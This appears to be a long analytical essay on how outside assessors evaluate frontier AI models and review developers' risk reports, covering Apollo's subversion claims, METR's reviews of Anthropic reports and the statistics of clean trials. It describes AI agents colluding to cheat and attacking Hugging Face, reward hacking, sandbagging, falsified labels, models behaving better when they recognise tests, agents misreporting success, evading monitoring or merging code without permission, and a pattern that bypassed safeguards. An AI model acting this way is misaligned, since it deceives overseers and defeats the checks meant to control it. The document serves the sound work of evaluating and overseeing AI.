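Timing limits what an assessor can see as much as secrecy does. Apollo Research gives three reasons why a test of the final checkpoint misses important risks. First, companies use models internally, often long before release, and a model that works against its developer could do damage then, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls, which a test of the model does not examine. Third, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which can distort the result.

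Models used internally may also have fewer safeguards than those customers get. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which happened too early in development for such a test to catch. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents in separate *sandboxes*, closed environments meant to keep software away from other systems. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 of the agents worked together on a message board to cheat on their task. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face to try to get the answers.

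Apollo is right about the timing, but the incident shows that early access is not enough. OpenAI's staff had far more access than any outside assessor and still missed several chances to catch the problem. Jackson and Ford report that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board. The outside investigators arrived only after the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, a period that began about a month after the first sighting. An assessor already working inside OpenAI in May might have recognised the warning, but only if someone had shown it to them or they had been looking in the right place.

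Tests of finished models had also given some warning. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and standard hacking tests had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. This is some evidence that outside tests were useful. But showing that a model can break into a company doesn't establish that it will try to during a test, or that its developer will be slow to notice.

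A later Apollo paper makes it easier to see which questions need earlier access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make confidently about *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
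3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Somebody would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An assessor with only the final checkpoint can examine the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. To examine the others, it needs records of training and internal use, which the company has to keep from the start because missing logs cannot be recreated later.

One proposed remedy is to make companies wait before using a new model internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The fingerprint would let the auditor confirm later which version the company had tested. The rule would slow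 companies down, and it might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since the agents were taking a test at the time. Its main benefit would be to give assessors time to examine a model before the company relies on it.

### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is meant to let assessors see more, and see it sooner. The company announced it on 15 October 2026, and it includes equipment and office space for six METR staff. They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

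If METR can look up what the risk team can look up, it can check whether the team's report left out something inconvenient. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. But if some part of the company keeps information from the risk team, METR would need broader permission than the team has to find it.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it kept the right to require narrow redactions. In France, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) ran under a headline saying that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. This is true of their conclusions but too strong for their evidence, which Anthropic can require them to redact. Redactions made for a narrow purpose can still remove a great deal, as happened in METR's November assessment.

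Anthropic's other assessors get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. This may make sense for a specialist. SecureBio, for example, could test whether a model helps with biological weapons without reading the minutes of a meeting about training budgets. But when Anthropic says it works with several independent evaluators, that does not mean they all see what METR sees or can publish as freely.

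METR has broader access at Anthropic than OpenAI agreed to in November, when it gave each of four assessors a defined project. The breadth of METR's access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but AAL-2 calls for months of direct evidence, and METR's first assessment came out only three weeks after the announcement. METR may reach AAL-2 if it stays and can keep asking new questions as Anthropic changes.

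### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published shortly after the companies made their September pledges, asks how anyone can ensure that the results of this access are useful. The challenge is fair, because a desk and a login give an assessor only the chance to learn something, and a company can announce them before the assessor has checked any claims.

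For access to produce evidence, the assessor has to start with a claim that could turn out to be false. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests three questions in a guide for policymakers: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and what shows that the test supports the claim? It gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This does not prove that the model reasons like an expert mathematician, because mathematicians also need abilities that the contest doesn't test. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, makes the same demand of AI safety evaluations, which she thinks people should read as critically as any other scientific experiment.

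Suppose a developer claims that it would detect a model's subversive reasoning. If it shows an assessor its monitoring software, the assessor has access, but to get evidence the assessor has to run known examples of bad behaviour through the monitor and count how many it flags. The assessor then has to check that the examples resemble what the company's agents do in practice, and that the monitor is running wherever those agents work. If the monitor flags nine in ten examples but covers only half of the agents, the developer's claim is false, even though the monitor's score or seeing the software might have made it seem true.

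The assessor also needs the skill to recognise what it sees. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Embedded work is particularly hard to repeat. If six people at one organisation are the only outsiders who can see certain records, no other outsider can rerun their analysis and find a mistake. The developer could let a second team repeat some checks under the same security rules, but that would cost more and expose its secrets to more people, so it would probably have to be limited to the most important ones.

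Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work "may not amount to much" if assessors have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It says the work should centre on confirming or refuting the developer's stated safety claims. Executives would at least find a clear refutation harder to ignore than a long list of observations.

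An assessor can also treat a refusal as evidence. Under professional standards, when a company withholds records without a good reason, its financial auditors should reflect this in their opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors likewise to draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal, with a fair process for settling disputes. Readers benefit only if the contract lets the assessor publish what it asked for and did not get, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does.

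## How assessors test a model and what a result can show

Once an assessor has a claim that could turn out to be false, they work out what people would see if the claim were false and build tasks that give the model a fair chance to show it. The assessor then tries to get the model's best performance, scores the results and states what those results don't establish.

Suppose a developer claims that its model would never sabotage safety research. If that were false, the model might sometimes deliberately mislabel training data for a safety filter. The assessor can test this by giving the model that job many times, using data whose correct labels are already known. Wrong labels alone would not prove sabotage, because the model may be bad at labelling. So the assessor also reads the model's reasoning, or compares its error rate on a similar job where sabotage would achieve nothing. The assessor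 can then say how often the model falsified labels in this job, with these tools and instructions, which is a much narrower finding than the developer's claim.

### Apollo's four claims

In its work at OpenAI, Apollo Research applies the same method to a whole safety case, starting from the four claims about subversion that it published in October 2026. The table pairs each claim with evidence that would count against it. This evidence is inferred from the wording of the claims and is not Apollo's test plan.

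| Claim | What an assessor might find if it were false | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training episodes in which the model got around its controls and scored well for it | Rewards that taught the habit indirectly |
| Strong tests suggest no tendency towards subversion | Runs in which the model switches off monitoring or falsifies data | Situations nobody tried; good behaviour that depends on recognising a test |
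| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of an agent widening its own permissions or hiding its actions | Activity that the company did not log |
| Somebody would detect subversive reasoning | Planted examples that the monitors miss | Reasoning that the model does not write down |

These claims partly depend on one another. Clean logs from internal use are weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt, so an assessor needs to know how well the monitoring works before relying on the logs.

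Apollo has proposed a *training-run assessment* to check the claim about training. The assessor looks at checkpoints saved during training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer can reward bad behavior without meaning to. For example, if an agent tampers with the program that scores its work and gets full marks, training will make it more likely to tamper again.

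Two of the claims had become easier to meet by the time OpenAI announced the project in November. Apollo had wanted strong tests to suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion. In OpenAI's wording, quoted by Mowshowitz, strong tests "do not elicit subversion", which describes the test results and leaves readers to judge the model. Apollo had also wanted a developer to be able to say that subversive reasoning *would be detected*. In the November version, it only had to be *detectable*, and a company could arguably meet that with a good monitor that it had not switched on everywhere. Apollo used similar wording in its own announcement.

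The project may also cover less than the claims do. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo could still refute a claim if it found one clear case of subversion in such a small sample, but it could not confirm that subversion never happened elsewhere.

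### Drawing out what a model can do

A *capability* test measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer network. A *tendency* test (researchers usually say "propensity") measures whether it does something when nobody has told it to. A capability test understates the danger when the assessor doesn't try hard enough to get the model to succeed, and a tendency test may miss dangerous behaviour that is too rare to appear during testing.

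OpenAI's guide *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) mostly covers capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI asks assessors to state which of three kinds of claim they are testing: that a model can do something, that a safeguard withstands attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies.

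Much of OpenAI's advice concerns the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. A model may finish a long task with one harness but not with another. GPT-5.5, for example, did better in simulated network attacks when its harness preserved important details as the record of a long task grew. An assessor who used a simpler harness would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

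A model's score also depends on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) it is allowed to use. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens on simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound, which is right because a larger budget might raise it further. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, an attacker who can keep trying will pay about $500 per success.

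Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then checked the runs and found that the model had passed some tasks by *reward hacking*, exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A model may also have seen the answers in its training data or found them online. A model can score too low because it refuses a task, because the task is impossible, or because it is *sandbagging*, meaning deliberately underperforming. OpenAI wants assessors to look for all these problems every time and report how they changed the score.

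A safeguard test has to use the methods of the attacker it is meant to represent. AISI's experts found a single pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically. A tester who only typed prompts by hand might have missed how easily an attacker could repeat the attack.

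OpenAI has an interest in how people test its products, but most of this advice makes its models look more capable and therefore more dangerous. Its request that assessors run at least a baseline through Codex is also reasonable, because many customers use it. Assessors should still try other harnesses, because a determined attacker would try them too.

Even with a strong effort, assessors can fail to find a model's limit if the tasks are too easy. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon came close to full marks on Apollo Research's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and outscored the humans Apollo compared it with. Apollo says on its page *A Science of Scheming* that these results left it less confident about where the model's abilities end.

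Capability tests provide little evidence of how a model ordinarily behaves, because assessors often run them with safeguards lowered, as OpenAI (2026) points out in a post on outside hacking tests. Lowering safeguards also makes testing riskier. Two of OpenAI's testing partners found that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of their tests.

### What 300 clean trials can show

To test a model's tendency to misbehave, an assessor typically gives it many chances to do so and counts the failures. Suppose the model never fails in 300 trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and lower for any higher *p*. The assessor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

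A statistical shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. Here that is 3/300, or 1%.

A popular model may handle a million requests in a short time, and a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the assessor can't tell from this test. A model that fails once in a thousand uses would pass all 300 trials about 74% of the time and then fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To bring the upper bound down to ten failures in a million, the assessor would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

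Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues against dismissing red-team tests. For harms that occur in around 1% of trials, 299 trials without a failure meet the usual 95% standard, and AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520. Rare harms are harder to test for. Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an example of the largest feasible test. For a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, passing every prompt would not even halve the odds that the model fails at that rate rather than at half that rate. If the harm is help with a biological weapon, a developer might care about rates well below that.

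The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the assessor runs 10 prompts 30 times each, and the model reacts to a given prompt in the same way every time. The 300 trials then provide only 10 independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%. Models usually vary somewhat between runs, so the real bound would lie between 26% and the figure for 300 independent trials. Running each prompt only once can make the failure rate look too low. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were close to zero after a few runs per prompt and settled at a higher level only after more repeats. A good test therefore needs many different prompts and several runs of each.

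Published figures often don't allow this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how developers count. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each. Google counted a success if the model completed a challenge at least once, and allowed between 5 and 30 attempts. A reader can't put any of these numbers directly into the rule of three. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even less useful, since it could mean no failures in 20 trials or 4 failures in 10,000, rounded down.

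Results also depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects the number of incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers. The second adds answers where the model should have refused but didn't, and the third also adds gibberish. An assessor who picks a definition after seeing the results could choose the one that makes the model look best.

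### When the model recognises the test

The sampling calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble real use. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the assessor is measuring its behaviour under observation. More trials of the same kind will make that measurement more precise, but they won't show how the model behaves in real use.

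For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real uses but never when it detects signs of a test, and it detects them in 90% of 300 trials. Only about 30 trials would then reflect real use. The model would have a 55% chance of showing no misbehavior in any trial, yet it would misbehave about 20,000 times in a million real uses.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this kind of recognition in six models that anyone can download. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the differences in the models' activations between the two kinds of prompt to build a gauge of how test-like a model's internal state was. They then tested the gauge on real conversations and questions from an honesty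 benchmark. Given one of each, the gauge correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are from the layer where the gauge worked best.

As in Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview, the models rarely mentioned their apparent awareness of being tested. The researchers collected 3,000 answers from each model to the honesty questions and had GPT-5.4 check them for signs of awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none, and the gauge did little to predict which answers would show some. Benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style as well as purpose, so the gauge may partly have detected style. The experiment also doesn't show that the models behaved differently when they recognised a test.

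In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a small experiment from November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a *honeypot*, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, which suggests that its good behaviour in obvious traps does not carry over to less obvious ones.

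Other experiments support this conclusion. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly more often when researchers deleted its remarks about being tested, as described in the previous section. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some honeypots after Anthropic altered its internal state to suppress such remarks. Altering a model's internals may have other effects too, which makes the Claude result weaker evidence.

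Low rates of misbehavior in a commissioned assessment can be hard to interpret when the model recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2026, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra remarked on being tested in 41–51% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A month later, Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved much less than its predecessors, and at one point it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

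Sometimes an assessor reaches no conclusion. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Heidari and colleagues cite a case that matches this one, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess an Anthropic model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would be unreliable. A refusal is more useful to readers than a low misbehaviour rate with a caveat in a footnote, provided the developer doesn't then release the model as if it had passed.

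The next step is to measure how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed strong signs of awareness in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint seems fair, because a model that notices every test but behaves the same would be much less worrying than one that rarely notices but behaves very differently when it does.

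### Three days with a version that may change

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Three days is long enough to produce thousands of automated runs, but not to notice that the model has recognised a scenario as a test, build a more convincing one and start again. In capability tests, a short window also limits how many harnesses an assessor can try.

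Apollo also tested only a near-final version of Astra, so later training could have changed the model's behaviour. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo later compared the early version of Claude Opus 4 that it had tested in 2025 with the released version. The released version schemed half as often when the prompt gave it no particular goal, but there was no significant change when the prompt pushed it strongly towards a goal. Apollo had recommended against deploying the early version, and after the comparison it was still unsure whether that advice had been adequate or too cautious.

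In this case the later training helped, at least in one setting, but such training isn't guaranteed to work. If a developer responds to an unfavourable result by training the model on similar scenarios, the model may become more honest or may only learn to recognise those scenarios, and assessors can't tell which by repeating the original test.

### More realistic tests, real use and findings that expire

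One response is to make tests harder to tell from real work. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) and colleagues at Google placed coding tasks inside the company's own alignment research code. Gemini models did not scheme there unprompted, although they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to pursue goals or gave them a hidden goal. They showed little awareness of being tested, and when they did show it, the wording of the prompt was usually the cause rather than the test environment. Google was studying its own models, and an outside assessor would need access to the same code to repeat the study. UK AISI is working on something similar for outsiders. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how models might behave when AI companies use them internally.

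Assessors can also design tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so one failed attack would multiply the odds that the model is safe by nine. With a standard set of prompts, if the unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much. But the team has to know its success rates against both kinds of model to rely on such figures. It could estimate them by attacking models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe, but these may be easier to break than a model that became unsafe by accident.

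Records of real use avoid much of the awareness problem because nobody has staged the situation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of exaggerating success and severe cases of evading monitoring each appeared in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. Others merged code without permission or claimed approval they had not received. The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Records of real use also reveal a problem only after it has reached someone, so they are a poor way to find out whether a model will help with a catastrophic attack.

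Neither approach stops a finding from going out of date. OpenAI recommends that reports specify the model tested, its reasoning setting, its tools, its harness and its safeguards. An assessor could turn that list into expiry conditions, so that the finding lapses if the developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools or loosens a filter. A capability finding might also lapse after a few months, or when somebody publishes a better harness, because either can make an unchanged model more dangerous. Minor updates are frequent, so an assessor would have to decide which ones matter. It might rerun a small set of tests after each update and repeat the full assessment only if the results change.

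## How assessors review a company's own risk report

When assessors review a risk report, they look for flaws in the developer's argument. The developer has already chosen the evidence and drawn a conclusion, whereas assessors running a test decide what would count as a failure. Reviewers might ask whether a survey let people express doubt, or whether a conclusion about one model also holds for the next. Few of these questions require new experiments, so a small team can review a long argument in weeks.

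METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments in this way between August 2025 and May 2026. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic wrote partly as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

### From the draft to the published review

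METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the fullest account of the procedure. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small group at METR an unredacted draft, along with the redactions it planned to make. The group could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also provided a draft of its internal review, samples of data from its earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model was below a threshold for autonomy. It let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of the model.

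METR then sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*. This is a list of assumptions that the assessor needs to make but can't easily check, and the company says whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains why. METR's list included these assumptions:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability.
- Training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating.
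- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on a test at any point in training.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

The assumption about penalties matters because a model that is penalized for writing such thoughts may learn to leave them out, and its reasoning would then look harmless.

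A checklist doesn't prove anything by itself, but it means a company with something to hide has to make a specific false statement, which is riskier than leaving a topic out of a report. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had *not* seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched the company's. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately, but it interviewed only one person. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but one interview is very weak evidence about a whole company. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers can see only the questions.

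The written questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A test of the finished model would have been unlikely to reveal this, because the question was about how Anthropic had trained it. The episode also suggests that a company can unintentionally give an assessor a wrong answer. METR also asked how much more computing had effectively gone into this model than into earlier ones, but it could not verify the estimates it received.

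METR also commented on the redactions, considering how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were fair, whether the company had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's, and whether any hidden passage mattered to a point on which METR disagreed. The redactions were fairly small and mostly concerned training methods and differences between models. METR thought them justified, but it asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed about the model's abilities compared with earlier ones. In response, Anthropic added that it had shown METR an estimate of the increase in computing, but it didn't disclose the figure to readers.

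Before METR could publish, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information. It made no changes in 2025. For the two reviews in spring 2026, Anthropic could also veto publication, a right METR hoped to remove from later agreements. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review never appeared. Anthropic still held a veto over a lighter review of part of its August 2026 report but did not use it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

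### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's pilot report was about *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code to help a future model, or poisoning the data used to train its successor. It gave three general reasons for thinking all nine unlikely: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

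METR rated each major claim separately on the information provided, the quality of the reasoning and how far METR agreed with the claim. It also classed its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the report's main conclusion. Only a critical issue would affect the conclusion, and METR found none in any of the three reviews.

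METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but disagreed mainly about what a model can do without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not carry out a complicated deception this way. METR accepted this, but argued that recognising a test and behaving well in it might be simple enough to become a habit during training that never shows in the model's written reasoning.

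METR still considered this unlikely, because of its experience with previous models and Opus 4's very limited abilities. That was a reasonable judgement in 2025. But an argument that depends on a model being too limited to cause trouble gets weaker with every new model, even if the developer's tests stay just as good.

Anthropic also fixed many problems during the review. An earlier version of METR's review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version had 3 and 9, including some new ones. The fixes improved the report, but they also mean that the published review describes a document METR had already helped to repair. METR gave only the totals for the earlier version and did not list the issues.

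### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

METR handled this better in March 2026, when it published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a draft on 11 February, asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and listed the objections it had dropped. It recommends that readers use the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

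The two versions of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* show what Anthropic's revision of its report achieved. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In the February draft, Anthropic had argued as though dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that they could also arise in other stages of training. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce such goals. METR also dropped a complaint that Anthropic had not said clearly enough what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

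METR's larger objections remained after three weeks of editing. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the company's tests. METR was uncertain about this in both versions, because it expected the model to recognise many of the tests as artificial and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. Resolving this objection would have required new experiments.

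While estimating time horizons, METR had itself found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR's setup and its method of catching cheats had both changed. METR did not think that cheating on a task shows that a model is plotting anything. But it knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, so it suspected there might be more.

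The private correspondence also affected METR's opinion. For example, one of Anthropic's tests measured whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported a worryingly strong result, then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

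METR agreed with the main conclusion in both versions that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR had to rely much more on this kind of evidence in its next review.

### The right answer for inadequate reasons

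In a separate risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic considered the danger that AI could take over research and development. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it understands that field best. From these two points, it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

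Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey.

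The survey's most damaging fault was its choice of answers. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody expected the model to reach the threshold, although a 40% chance is much too high to call the risk very low.

The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Its opening line said that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Even so, three people at first answered that a replacement was likely within three months, and two answered that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with all five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about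 the model on reflection.

The misunderstandings may well have been real. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But employees who had given reassuring answers could also have misunderstood the question, and following up only with those who hadn't tends to make the overall result more reassuring. METR also doubted that employees could judge such things well, because its earlier trials had found that developers are often wrong about how AI affects their work.

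Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, it told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. METR said this miscounted a missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. One answer out of 16 would not have changed the result much, but readers of the public report could not have discovered the mistake.

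METR's other main objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that ruling out full automation of research doesn't rule out dangerously fast progress. Progress could still become that fast if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR's ratings show how it could reject the argument and accept the conclusion:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
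|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

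METR agreed with the claim about the model's abilities and with the conclusion about risk, but was not convinced that the first established the second. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this work, and because in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. METR says that if it had had only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information, and might have rated some of the issues critical.

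The two judgements are consistent, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A bigger concern is that METR relied on evidence that emerged after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Nobody could have known at release that the following months would be uneventful. METR's agreement is good evidence that the risk was low, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for saying so at the time. Assessors also can't draw on such evidence for a model that the public has not yet used. METR limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and specifically excluded the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

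As in March, METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version assumes that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer, so it dropped that issue and had no remaining complaint about how the company presented its evidence. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question, so it dropped a minor issue about the word's absence. METR kept everything else, including its finding that the evidence was inadequate. Rewording the report could not fix that, because Anthropic would have to survey people again with better questions.

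### Problems that are not in the draft

Reviewers can criticise a weak argument more easily than they can notice a missing one. In another part of the February report, Anthropic overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" because of this omission. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological weapons, so it was not responsible for this mistake. But a reviewer who started from Anthropic's draft could easily have missed the platforms too. The checklist and interviews might have helped if somebody had thought to ask about contractors.

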